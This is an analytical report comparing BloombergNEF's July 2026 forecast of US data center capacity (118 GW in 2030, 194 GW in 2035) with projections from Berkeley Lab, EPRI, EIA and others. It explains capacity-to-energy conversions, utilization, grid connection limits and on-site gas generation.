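# BloombergNEF's July 2026 US data center forecast compared with other projections of power demand

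## How data center power demand is measured

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers, data storage devices and the network equipment that connects them. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). That estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a government research laboratory in California. Since 2023, companies have announced far larger sites for artificial intelligence, and utilities, regulators and investors want to know how much electricity those sites will use before anyone pays for the power plants and lines to supply them.

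Many organizations now forecast data center power demand, but they use different units. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), published in July by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts 118 gigawatts of US data center capacity by 2030. Berkeley Lab uses terawatt-hours, grid operators forecast the highest demand of a summer or winter, and news reports often give a percentage of US electricity. Comparing these numbers requires arithmetic and at least one assumption, usually about how much of their capacity the data centers use.

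### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity at a given moment, and is measured here in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Energy is the amount of electricity the equipment uses over a period, and is measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill. The February *Short-Term Energy Outlook* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA 2026) estimates that the average residential customer used 10,494 kilowatt-hours in 2025, so one terawatt-hour would supply about 95,000 homes for a year.

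### Installed capacity, IT capacity and peak load

Installed capacity is the maximum power, in gigawatts, that operating data centers are designed to draw. IT capacity is the part that serves computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Developers often give the size of a campus in gigawatts without specifying which they mean. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) explain in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's latest national estimate, that the industry uses "power capacity" for two different quantities. Nameplate capacity is the computing load that the building's electrical infrastructure can serve. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power that the operator requests from the utility at the point of connection. The interconnection figure covers the whole facility plus a design margin, so it is normally larger for the same site.

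Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, normally averaged over a year. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went to the computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate a national average of 1.45 in 2024, down from 1.55 in 2018, and only 1.145 for facilities that serve AI equipment, many of which use liquid cooling. At a PUE of 1.45, every 100 kilowatt-hours of computing comes with another 45 for cooling and electrical losses, compared with 14.5 at a PUE of 1.145.

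PUE gives only a rough conversion between IT capacity and installed capacity because it describes energy use over a whole year, while builders have to size the cooling for the hottest days. It also does not measure whether the computers do useful work, since an idle server still counts as computing equipment.

Peak load is the highest demand on a grid in a year or season, measured in gigawatts. Grid operators plan around it because they need enough power plants and lines to meet it. A data center adds to the peak only the power it draws during the peak hour, which may be well below its installed capacity. Smith and colleagues therefore caution that the generation a grid must add for new data centers may not equal the interconnection capacity their owners request.

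Load factor, a related measure, is average demand divided by peak demand, and it shows how steady a customer's use is. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) puts the load factor of data centers at 80% to 90%, compared with 30% to 40% for homes. The authors work at the consultancy E3, and the data center company CloudHQ paid for the study. Load factor is easily confused with utilization, which is average demand divided by installed capacity. A campus with 1 GW of installed capacity that peaks at 0.6 GW and averages 0.51 GW has a load factor of 85% but a utilization of 51%.

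### Why data centers draw less than their capacity

Part of the gap between capacity and use is deliberate, because operators install spare power and cooling equipment to keep service running during faults and routine maintenance. Smith and colleagues cite these needs to explain why data centers use only around 50% of their interconnection capacity, though they add that the evidence for this figure is thin. Companies are trying to use more of that capacity through new power system designs and closer management of demand.

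New halls also fill gradually. An operator may secure power for a full campus years before the last servers arrive, and has good reason to ask early. *Are data centers reserving too much grid power?* (2025), from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies how they run, puts the wait for a grid connection at more than five years in many of the most crowded areas. Computing's *Datacentres accused of hoarding power capacity as AI demand surges*, an article on the institute's research, reports that operators routinely request extra capacity, sometimes for growth that never happens.

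Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power draw by weighting its busy and idle power by the share of time it spends in each state. They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. They assume 80% utilization for servers that train AI models, because these run for long stretches. Servers that answer users' requests, a task called inference, need capacity for peak demand but do much less the rest of the time, so their assumed utilization reaches only 20% by 2030. If a busy server drew its full rated power, these values would give an average draw of 84% of rated power for training and 36% for inference. Actual averages would be lower because busy servers generally draw less than their rated power.

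The inference values are uncertain. Some industry experts told the Berkeley Lab team that idle power in commercial AI data centers could be as high as 50% of rated power, while a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% assumption. When the team raised both idle power and inference utilization to 30%, projected national consumption in 2030 rose by about a fifth, even with no additional equipment. Forecasts that assume the same capacity could therefore still differ substantially in energy consumption.

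The meaning of "utilization" depends on the denominator. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) distinguishes three possible definitions of a data center's maximum computing power: the nameplate power of the installed machines, the maximum that a manufacturer's calculator predicts for them, and the power that the building allocates to them. A draft French tax rule would require utilization of at least 55%. Rahkonen judges that few if any data centers would meet this threshold under the nameplate definition, while some might under the manufacturer's. The rest of this comparison uses installed capacity as the denominator unless a source specifies another.

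### Converting capacity into consumption

A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The general conversion is:

TWh per year = GW of installed capacity × 8.76 × utilization

For a campus with 1 GW of installed capacity, the results are as follows.

| Utilization | Average draw | Annual consumption | Average US homes using the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 GW | 4.38 TWh | about 417,000 |
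| 60% | 0.6 GW | 5.26 TWh | about 501,000 |
| 80% | 0.8 GW | 7.01 TWh | about 668,000 |

Increasing utilization from 50% to 80% raises consumption by 60%. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) applies both rates to one set of very large proposed projects and gets totals of 528 TWh and almost 850 TWh a year. If the starting figure is IT capacity, the calculation also needs PUE. A site with 1 GW of IT capacity, computing equipment at 60% utilization and a PUE of 1.145 would use about 6.0 TWh a year, compared with 5.26 TWh if PUE were left out.

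The reverse calculation, from energy to capacity, is just as sensitive to the assumed utilization or load factor. Smith and colleagues assume 50% utilization to estimate interconnection capacity. *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024), by the consultancy E3, converts other organizations' energy estimates with a load factor of 86%. For 100 TWh a year, the 50% assumption gives 22.8 GW and the 86% assumption gives 13.3 GW. Because load factor is the ratio of average to peak demand, the E3 result is better read as an estimate of the data centers' own peak draw than of their installed capacity.

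Press reports sometimes confuse power with energy. Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) gave data centers' future "annual energy use" as 74 to 132 gigawatts, but gigawatts are a unit of power. Berkeley Lab's range for 2028 was 325 to 580 TWh, an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. Dividing that draw by 50% utilization gives 74 to 132 GW, so the article's figures were evidently capacity. A reader who took 74 GW as a constant draw would calculate about 650 TWh a year, double the laboratory's lower figure.

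The formula is exact, but its result depends on the utilization rate, which outsiders seldom know. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation of the laboratory's earlier estimates, Smith (2025) warned that nameplate capacity "does not necessarily relate directly to the peak load of the facility" or to any value that would allow a conversion into consumption. The 2026 update repeats the caution and notes a lack of data on how average demand, maximum demand, nameplate capacity and requested interconnection capacity relate at real sites. A single national rate also hides differences between kinds of data center because, as BloombergNEF points out, utilization profiles vary by workload. Any consumption figure derived from a capacity forecast is best treated as a range.

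### Shares of US electricity

Stating data center demand as a percentage of US consumption in a future year also requires a forecast of how much electricity everyone else will use. EIA puts total US consumption in 2025 at 4,195 TWh. If data centers use 600 TWh in 2030, that would be 14.3% of the 2025 total. Smith and colleagues calculate their 2030 shares from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, and their percentages imply a national total of about 5,500 TWh. The same 600 TWh would be 10.9% of that total.

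Forecasts of total power consumption also change. In February 2026, EIA expected consumption of 4,372 TWh in 2027; by July, it had raised that forecast to 4,399 TWh, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). A revision of that size barely affects data centers' percentage of the total, but forecasts for 2030 or 2035 are much more uncertain.

National power demand includes data centers, so a forecaster who raises the estimate for data centers has to raise the national total too. If the rest of the country uses 4,000 TWh and data centers use 600 TWh, data centers' share is 13.0%. Dividing the same 600 TWh by an older total that allowed only 300 TWh for data centers gives 14.0%. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the reliability corporation's total includes data center use consistent with their own estimate.

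The percentage also depends on which official total is used as the denominator. The 4,195 TWh consists of 4,058 TWh that suppliers sold to customers and 137 TWh of "direct use", mostly electricity that businesses generate on their own premises. Total generation was higher, at 4,421 TWh, partly because power lines lose some electricity. The hypothetical 600 TWh would be 14.8% of sales but 13.6% of generation.

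### What a count includes

Cryptocurrency is mined in buildings full of specialized computers that use a lot of power, and forecasters disagree on whether these buildings are data centers. Berkeley Lab excludes them, as does the Congressional Research Service's figure for 2023. S&P Global (2026) includes them in its outlook for data center demand. EIA includes both AI and cryptocurrency sites when it attributes rising US power consumption to data centers, Reuters reported in July.

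Estimates based on server shipments can include small server rooms in offices, hospitals and universities. Lists of construction projects miss most of these rooms because they aren't publicly announced. This omission affects estimates of current consumption more than forecasts of growth, which comes mainly from large sites.

Developers are increasingly turning to on-site generation, meaning power plants at a data center that supply it directly, to avoid the wait for a grid connection. S&P Global counts only grid power. BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast also covers data centers that would run on their own gas plants, and Berkeley Lab counts the electricity that equipment uses regardless of its source. In EIA's statistics, a data center's use of its own generation belongs under direct use, so it appears in total consumption but not in sales. A campus that supplied all its own power could therefore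 add 1 GW to a count of installed capacity without adding to a utility's peak load.

### Methods of forecasting

Some forecasters compile data center capacity that is operating, under construction or announced, then estimate how much of the planned capacity will open. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), uses this method. Others, including Berkeley Lab, start from the chips and servers that manufacturers expect to ship and calculate the electricity needed to run them. Some model the whole energy system, with data centers as one source of demand. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) does this and presents its results as alternative futures rather than predictions. Grid operators and utilities use the connection requests and contracts in their own territories to estimate how much each new customer will add to peak load.

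## BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast

### The base case

BloombergNEF (BNEF) published its forecast on July 21, 2026. In its base case, installed US data center capacity reaches 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Capacity was just over 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). It would grow 2.5-fold in five years and about fourfold in ten, adding about 14 GW a year until 2030 and 15 GW a year after that.

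BNEF also forecast data centers' share of national electricity consumption. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports a rise from 5.9% today to about 20% in 2035, and Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) gives around 12% for 2030. BNEF expects training and running AI models to account for more than half of total capacity. The next largest use is colocation, in which a data center's owner rents space to other companies for their own equipment.

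BNEF also published an AI chip scenario, which is based on expected chip sales and meant as an upper bound. Its analysts told Utility Dive that the base case is relatively conservative and sits in the middle of other organizations' estimates. The highest and lowest of those estimates for 2030 differ by about 100 GW, so a forecast in the middle could still be far from the eventual result.

### From project pipeline to forecast

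Only paying clients can read the full report. BNEF's public summaries and its analysts' interviews describe the main steps of the method but give few of the input figures.

BNEF's forecast starts with a list of individual projects. In December 2025, Utility Dive reported that BNEF's project tracker classified planned data centers as under construction, committed or early-stage. By July 2026, the list included more than 70 projects of about a gigawatt or more, some as large as 10 GW. A year earlier, BNEF's analysts had considered a 1 GW project large.

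Only a small part of the project pipeline is under construction. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 15.9 GW under construction in the US at the end of September 2025, roughly one year of growth in the base case. The true amount was probably higher, because the figure covers only IT capacity and Arnold suspected that new construction starts were being reported late. Even so, construction had not begun on most of the 71 GW that BNEF expects to open between the end of 2025 and 2030.

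BNEF then applies the completion rates of past projects to estimate how much of the pipeline will be built, according to Latitude Media. Mark Daly, BNEF's head of technology and innovation and a co-author of the forecast, told the publication that these rates could be "too generous" under present conditions. Developers are competing for workers and electrical equipment, and grid connections are slow. Data centers have also become unpopular across the political spectrum. By July, fifteen state legislatures had considered temporary bans on new data centers, though nearly half of those proposals had already failed. New York had just enacted the first statewide moratorium, which lasts up to a year.

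The forecast also depends on when each project opens. BNEF divides development into a preconstruction phase, when a developer secures land, power and permits, and a construction phase. *Power for AI*, by BNEF analysts Kou and Limandibhratha, estimated in April 2025 that a typical US project spends 4.8 years in preconstruction and 2.4 years in construction. The July 2026 forecast uses separate estimates for different kinds of developer. BNEF found that timelines are getting shorter, which raises the forecast because more of the pipeline opens before 2030 or 2035.

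BNEF attributes the gap between its base case and the higher AI chip scenario to energy constraints, so the base case appears to allow for limits on how fast data centers can get electricity. BNEF also needs a utilization rate for each kind of work and a forecast of national consumption to calculate data centers' share of US electricity.

Several of the forecast's most important inputs are available only to clients. BNEF's public summary gives the growth of the project pipeline but not its total size, and it omits the completion rates, the utilization rates and the national consumption totals behind the 12% and 20% shares. It also does not explain how analysts handle duplicate projects. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told Utility Dive in 2025 that developers commonly "shop around" one project among neighboring jurisdictions.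 Unless analysts catch the duplicates, a list of announcements could count the same campus twice.

It is also unclear whether the 118 GW and 194 GW include cooling. The July summary describes the forecast as "installed" capacity, while Kou and Limandibhratha's chart of the pipeline and Arnold's construction count both measure only the computing load. If the 194 GW also covered only computing, the data centers would need about 222 GW in total, based on Berkeley Lab's estimated power usage effectiveness of 1.145 for AI facilities. The calculations below use the published figures as installed capacity for the whole facility.

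### Two upward revisions

BNEF has raised its forecast for 2035 twice in 15 months.

| Published | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2035 | Change in the 2035 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | not given | 78 GW | |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW | 106 GW | +36% |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW | +83% |

BNEF said its July 2026 forecast of 118 GW in 2030 was 52% higher than its December 2025 forecast, which implies a December figure of about 78 GW. Each revision brought capacity forward by about five years. In April 2025, BNEF expected 78 GW in 2035, and by December it expected that capacity in 2030. Its July 2026 forecast for 2030 was higher than its December forecast for 2035.

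In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha described their forecast as relatively conservative. They attributed this to the difficulty of securing land, power and permits and of managing construction, not to skepticism about the AI market. The increase in December came with many new and larger projects. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid* reported that analysts had added nearly 150 projects to the tracker in a year. Almost a quarter exceeded 500 megawatts (0.5 GW), more than double the previous year's share. Most of the increase came from early-stage projects, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025).

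Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called the 106 GW forecast "pretty conservative" compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others. Utility Dive, however, called it one of the more aggressive estimates so far.

BNEF says the biggest reason for the July revision was a further 101 GW of growth in the announced pipeline since December. Its forecast for 2035 rose by 88 GW over the same period. If the new projects accounted for the whole increase, BNEF would be assuming that about 87% of their capacity will be running by 2035, which is a high share for recent announcements. Other changes must explain some of the increase. BNEF found that more capacity was already operating in 2025 than it had thought, and shorter development times move some older projects from after 2035 to before it. BNEF has not published how much each change contributed,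 so outsiders can't tell whether the completion rate it assumes for the new projects is closer to 50% or 80%.

The increase of about 40 GW in the 2030 forecast is harder to explain by new announcements alone. BNEF says the larger pipeline raised the capacity likely to open by then. But at the average speeds BNEF reports, a project that entered preconstruction at the start of 2026 would open in 2031 if a hyperscaler built it and in 2034 if another company did. Projects announced this year can be running by 2030 only if their developers did much of the preparation before announcing them or build faster than average. Both are plausible for some projects, especially those with their own gas plants, but a forecast that depends on such projects leaves little room for delay.

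### The check against 2025

According to BNEF's July report, the US had just over 47 GW of installed data center capacity at the end of 2025. That was 16% more than BNEF had forecast, which implies a forecast of about 40.5 GW. Almost every region had more capacity than BNEF expected. The largest difference was on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. BNEF had estimated 7.4 GW there and now puts capacity at 8.9 GW, or 20% more.

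BNEF's longer-term forecast for Texas now looks much too low. In December 2025, it expected the state to reach 14 GW by 2035 (Axios, *The data center boom upwardly revised*, 2025). ERCOT's territory alone already had nearly two-thirds of that by the end of the month.

These results support BNEF's decision to raise its forecast, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the new figures for 2030 and 2035. Construction takes more than two years, so nearly everything that opened in 2025 was already being built when BNEF made its 2025 forecasts. If the comparison is with the December edition, less than a month of the forecast year remained, and the error was mostly an undercount of data centers that already existed. The July forecast depends much more on whether companies complete large early-stage projects, and it is too early to check this for most of them.

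### Who is building the data centers

For the first time, BNEF divided its forecast by type of developer. It expects hyperscalers, which it defines as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services, to have 57 GW of capacity in 2035 and all other developers to have 138 GW. The two figures add up to 195 GW because of rounding. BNEF describes this as a tripling for hyperscalers and nearly a quintupling for the rest, which implies that hyperscalers have about 19 GW today and the others about 28 GW. The hyperscalers' share of capacity would fall from about 40% to 29%.

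This division is based on who develops the sites, and hyperscalers may use much of the capacity that other companies build. Arnold reports that in the six months to March 2026, BNEF tracked leases that could be worth more than $100 billion in which hyperscalers rented computing capacity from "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Most of these leases run for five years, so a developer that relies on one could lose its main customer long before the facility wears out.

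The two groups work at different speeds. BNEF gives the following averages, from which the construction times follow by subtraction.

| Developer | Preconstruction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Others | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |

Nearly all of the three-year difference arises before construction starts. BNEF concludes that the type of operator matters most in this phase and that the risk of failure has historically fallen once construction begins. It is watching some markets, such as West Texas, where the risk during construction may be rising.

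BNEF also studied the 150 largest announced projects. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the largest 100, and those 52 have a combined capacity of 87 GW, or about 1.7 GW each. Experienced developers are also attempting much bigger projects than before. BNEF's "developer scaling factor" is the size of a project divided by the size of the largest one its developer had previously delivered. For the 100 largest projects, the median factor rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

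BNEF says that inexperience may not lead to cancellations but does increase the risk that projects run into trouble. Inexperience is also a reason to doubt that historic build rates apply. Those rates come from a period when data centers were much smaller. As of December 2025, only 10% of existing US data centers exceeded 50 megawatts, while most of those in development exceeded 100. Past construction of 50-megawatt halls near cities is a limited guide to how many newcomers will finish gigawatt campuses. The historic rates could be too low, since large projects may attract more capital and political support than small ones, but Daly is concerned that they are too high.

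### Regional shares

BNEF expects data centers to use 34% of the electricity in PJM Interconnection's territory by 2035 and 22% in ERCOT's. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers. At the end of 2025, PJM had about 16 GW of data center capacity, more than any other region.

The 34% is the share of PJM's own electricity that data centers would use, as ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* makes clear. It is easy to confuse with PJM's share of national data center capacity, which was also about 34% at the end of 2025 (16 GW of 47 GW). ERCOT's share of that capacity was about 19%.

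Converting the regional percentages into gigawatts would require BNEF's forecasts of total consumption in PJM and ERCOT, which are not public. In Texas, for example, data center capacity could grow quickly while data centers' share of ERCOT's consumption rose only moderately, if factories, oil fields and households also used much more electricity.

### What utilization the forecast implies

The published shares make it possible to estimate how intensively BNEF expects data centers to use their capacity. The calculation reverses the conversion from capacity to consumption:

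utilization = share of US electricity × US total in TWh ÷ (GW of installed capacity × 8.76)

The Energy Information Administration's total for 2025 is 4,195 TWh, and 5.9% of that is 248 TWh. Running 47 GW continuously for a year would use 412 TWh, so the implied utilization is about 60%.

This result depends on which electricity total BNEF used and the date of the capacity figure. If BNEF measures the share against electricity generated instead of electricity consumed, the total is larger. S&P Global, citing a study that used BNEF data, reports US generation of 4,514 TWh in 2025, and 5.9% of that gives a utilization of 65%. The 47 GW is a year-end count, and some of those data centers ran for only part of 2025. Kou and Limandibhratha put 2024 capacity at almost 35 GW. If capacity averaged about 41 GW over 2025, utilization of the available capacity was nearer 69%, though BNEF may since have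 revised its 2024 figure.

The calculation for 2030 and 2035 requires a forecast of the national total, and BNEF's is not public. The table therefore uses three assumptions about electricity consumption outside data centers, which was about 3,950 TWh in 2025. In each case, data centers make up 12% of the national total in 2030 and 20% in 2035. The third row starts from the 5,200 TWh of US generation that S&P Global considers possible by 2030, according to Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026).

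| Consumption outside data centers | US total, 2030 | Implied utilization, 2030 | US total, 2035 | Implied utilization, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2025 level | 4,486 TWh | 52% | 4,934 TWh | 58% |
| Grows 1% a year | 4,715 TWh | 55% | 5,451 TWh | 64% |
| Follows S&P Global to 2030, then stays level | 5,200 TWh | 60% | 5,720 TWh | 67% |

A constant utilization rate of 60% fits BNEF's figures for 2025 and can fit those for 2030, but it can't plausibly fit those for 2035. Between 2030 and 2035, capacity in the base case grows by 64%, while data centers' share of national electricity consumption grows by 67%. With constant utilization, data center consumption would also grow by 64%, so national consumption would have to shrink slightly. Data centers would be using about 400 TWh more per year by 2035, so all other users combined would have to cut their consumption by about 10%.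 Rounding in the published shares could reduce that cut to about 3%, but couldn't eliminate it. The same problem arises at any other constant rate, so BNEF almost certainly assumes that utilization rises in the early 2030s.

That would be consistent with its earlier work. Kou and Limandibhratha gave average hourly demand of 16 gigawatt-hours in 2024 and 49 gigawatt-hours in 2035, or average draws of 16 GW and 49 GW. Dividing these by their capacity figures gives utilization of 46% in 2024 and 63% in 2035. Energy Connects reported in December 2025 that one reason for the rise was that BNEF expected AI's share of capacity to grow from about 12% to nearly 40% by 2035, and AI work uses capacity more fully. AI's share is even larger in the July forecast.

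Utilization before 2030 is less certain. The Energy Information Administration expects national consumption of 4,399 TWh in 2027, which works out to growth of about 2.4% a year from 2025. At that pace, consumption would reach about 4,720 TWh in 2030, implying utilization of about 55%, lower than today. A temporary decline is plausible during rapid construction because new buildings take time to fill. Latitude Media reports that BNEF noted performance problems after startup at two large gas-powered AI sites, Stargate Abilene in Texas and Colossus 1 in Memphis, and warned that some capacity may take longer to reach full output. But the decline could also come from rounding and the assumed national total. If data centers' share in 2030 were 12.5% instead of 12%, implied utilization would be 57%.

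BNEF has also changed its estimates of current consumption, which makes comparisons between editions unreliable. In April 2025 it put data centers' share of US demand at 3.5%, or about 140 TWh based on the average draw for 2024. The current 5.9% is equivalent to 248 TWh, an increase of 77%, although BNEF's capacity figures rose by only about a third. Berkeley Lab had already estimated 176 TWh for 2023. At least part of the increase is therefore probably a correction to an estimate that was too low, so comparing the two percentages greatly overstates growth in consumption.

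BNEF's worldwide figures give a higher utilization rate. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* reports 84 GW of capacity and 500 TWh of consumption for 2025, which is 68% utilization. Subtracting the US figures leaves 37 GW and about 252 TWh for the rest of the world, or 78%. Such a large difference between the US and everywhere else is hard to believe, so BNEF's global and US figures probably use different definitions or come from different models.

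The table gives base-case ranges of about 540 to 620 TWh in 2030 and 990 to 1,140 TWh in 2035, for comparison with forecasts in terawatt-hours. The ranges reflect only different assumptions about the national total.

### Grid connections and on-site gas

The base case also depends on how quickly utilities can connect data centers. BNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. BNEF calculates that if that rate does not increase, companies will have to build 48 GW of on-site gas generation by 2035 to meet the base case.

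The published figures roughly reproduce this result. Growth from 47 GW to 194 GW adds 147 GW in ten years. Connecting 10 GW a year would cover 100 GW of that, leaving a shortfall of 47 GW. The 1 GW difference is within the rounding of the inputs. Tom's Hardware and other outlets gave different figures from the same report: a record of 7.1 GW a year and a 19 GW shortfall even with on-site gas.

The result depends heavily on the connection rate. At 12 GW a year, the need for on-site gas would fall to 27 GW, and at 8 GW a year it would rise to 67 GW. The assumed rate of 10 GW a year is a record, so BNEF's calculation requires utilities to match their best year ten times in a row. The subtraction also counts one gigawatt of gas plant for each gigawatt of data center. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for repairs and breakdowns, which would raise the figure, but data centers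 rarely draw their full capacity, so some sites might manage with smaller plants.

In July, BNEF counted 124 GW of planned on-site gas plants at US data centers, far more than the 48 GW in its base case. It could match 56% of the planned capacity, or about 69 GW, to a target opening date. The base case would need 39% of all the planned capacity, or 69% of the capacity with a date. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that only 2 GW of on-site gas power was operating at data centers worldwide and about 7.5 GW was under construction. Most of the US projects have not disclosed who will supply their equipment, according to Latitude Media.

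Staffing is another obstacle. Tim Hade, a senior vice president at the energy company Voltus, said on a Latitude Media podcast that forecasts underestimate how hard it is to run a private power system large enough for a data center, because too few people can do the electrical work. At the time of the forecast, Latitude Media counted one off-grid facility in the country, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. BNEF expects most data centers to connect to the grid eventually and to use their gas plants until then. The 48 GW is therefore best understood as capacity that would otherwise have to wait for the grid, and utilities could later have to serve much of it.

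### BNEF's November 2026 report

On November 11, BNEF published *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study of grid connection policies in 17 markets commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies. It forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of global electricity. That is almost double the 1,200 TWh that Kou and Limandibhratha gave in April 2025 for the same year. The July forecast's US base case of 990 to 1,140 TWh would be 42% to 48% of the global total in the November study. This share is plausible, since the US had more than half of global capacity in 2025, but it does not independently confirm the July forecast because BNEF produced both figures.

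The November study confirms that slow grid connections are leading developers to plan their own gas plants. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports 165 GW of announced gas capacity in the US, up from 124 GW in July. The 48 GW in BNEF's base case would now be 29% of the announced total. BNEF treats the 165 GW as an indication of potential scale, not a forecast of what companies will build. More proposals also do not relieve the shortage of turbines and skilled workers.

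BNEF warns that power plants meant to be temporary may keep running after data centers connect to the grid, because their owners will already have paid for them. Those data centers would still count in BNEF's capacity figures, but they would not add their full demand to utility forecasts.

The study also offers some evidence on how many proposed data centers are serious. After Ohio Power Company introduced a tariff that requires large-load applicants to make financial commitments, the demand waiting to connect fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. A utility's queue differs from BNEF's project list, and some of the withdrawn requests may have been duplicates or may have moved to another state. Still, the Ohio result is a reason for caution about any method that applies a high completion rate to early-stage projects.

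BNEF found that most new policies meant to speed up connections are too recent for anyone to measure their effect on waiting times. One example is a Texas process that studies large connection requests in groups. For now, the 10 GW record is the best available guide to how much the grid can connect in a year.

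## Other forecasts built from lists of data centers: EPRI and 451 Research

Two other organizations forecast US data center demand from the sites that companies are operating, building or planning. Unlike BNEF, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) publishes the completion rates it uses, so outsiders can see how much its forecast depends on them. 451 Research, a market research firm owned by S&P Global, expects 183 GW of demand in 2030, 55% more than BNEF's base case.

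### EPRI's three scenarios

For *Powering Intelligence 2026*, released in February, EPRI's analysts collected state-level data on data centers that were operating, under construction or announced. They divided the unfinished projects into three stages and assumed a different fraction of each would be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the fractions.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
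|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI estimates that data centers used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. In 2030 they would use roughly 380 TWh in the low scenario and 790 TWh in the high one. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the same study, puts IT capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. The estimates include small data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and they cover electricity from both the grid and on-site generation.

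The low and high scenarios both imply that the rest of the country will use about 3,850 TWh. At that level, the medium scenario's 13% share for data centers would be about 575 TWh. EPRI also says that national demand will grow by 2% to 3.6% a year, which implies a larger total and would put the medium scenario nearer 630 TWh. Both estimates are close to the 540 to 620 TWh that BNEF's base case implies for 2030.

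Dividing the energy by the capacity gives an implied utilization for 2030 of 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one, compared with 50% to 58% in 2024. These ratios overstate how heavily the computers are used, because the energy includes cooling and the capacity does not. Correcting for a power usage effectiveness between 1.145 and 1.45 lowers the 2030 range to between 47% and 68%.

EPRI apparently expects existing data centers to use more of their capacity too. In its low scenario, IT capacity grows by at most 21 GW while consumption grows by at least 188 TWh. Even if the new sites had the low cooling overhead of AI facilities, their computers would have to run at an average of about 90% of capacity all year to use that much electricity. EPRI notes that new data centers take several years to reach full demand, so some of the increase more likely comes from sites that opened recently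 and are still filling.

A second set of gigawatt figures from the same study is easy to confuse with the first. In *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, an EPRI presentation, Scott (2026) gives 45 GW for the low scenario and 94 GW for the high one but does not state what they measure. They are probably average draw, because they are within a few percent of the annual consumption divided by 8,760 hours. BNEF's 118 GW is above the 94 GW but below the 132 GW of IT capacity in EPRI's high scenario. The 132 GW is the better comparison because BNEF's figure is for installed capacity.

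EPRI says its new range is about 60% higher than its 2024 projections, mainly because of 18 months of new announcements and construction. It published two sets of projections in 2024. The highest scenario in the first set reached about 403 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Central, and the new high scenario is 96% above that, so the 60% probably refers to the second set. If both ends of the range rose by about 60%, the earlier range was about 240 to 490 TWh.

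Unlike BNEF, EPRI ends its forecast at 2030. EPRI reasons that data centers take long enough to develop that projects already announced give a view of demand in 2030, but demand after that will depend on projects nobody has announced yet. This is a fair objection to any 2035 forecast based on a list of projects, including BNEF's 194 GW.

### How completion rates change a forecast

The two hypothetical 100 GW pipelines below show the effect of EPRI's rates. The first has 20 GW under construction, 30 GW in advanced planning and 50 GW in early planning. The second has 10 GW, 20 GW and 70 GW in the same stages. The example takes "most" to mean 80%, because EPRI's summary gives no figure.

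| Scenario | Running by 2030, pipeline of 20/30/50 GW | Running by 2030, pipeline of 10/20/70 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.5 GW | 13 GW |
| Medium | 47.5 GW | 32 GW |
| High | 65 GW | 51 GW |

For the first pipeline, the medium result is the sum of 20 GW under construction, 22.5 GW from advanced planning (75% of 30 GW), and 5 GW from early planning (10% of 50 GW). It is 24 GW higher than the low result, with 15 GW of the difference due to raising the rate for advanced planning from 25% to 75%. The choice of 80% for "most" matters much less, since using 60% would reduce the low result by 4 GW.

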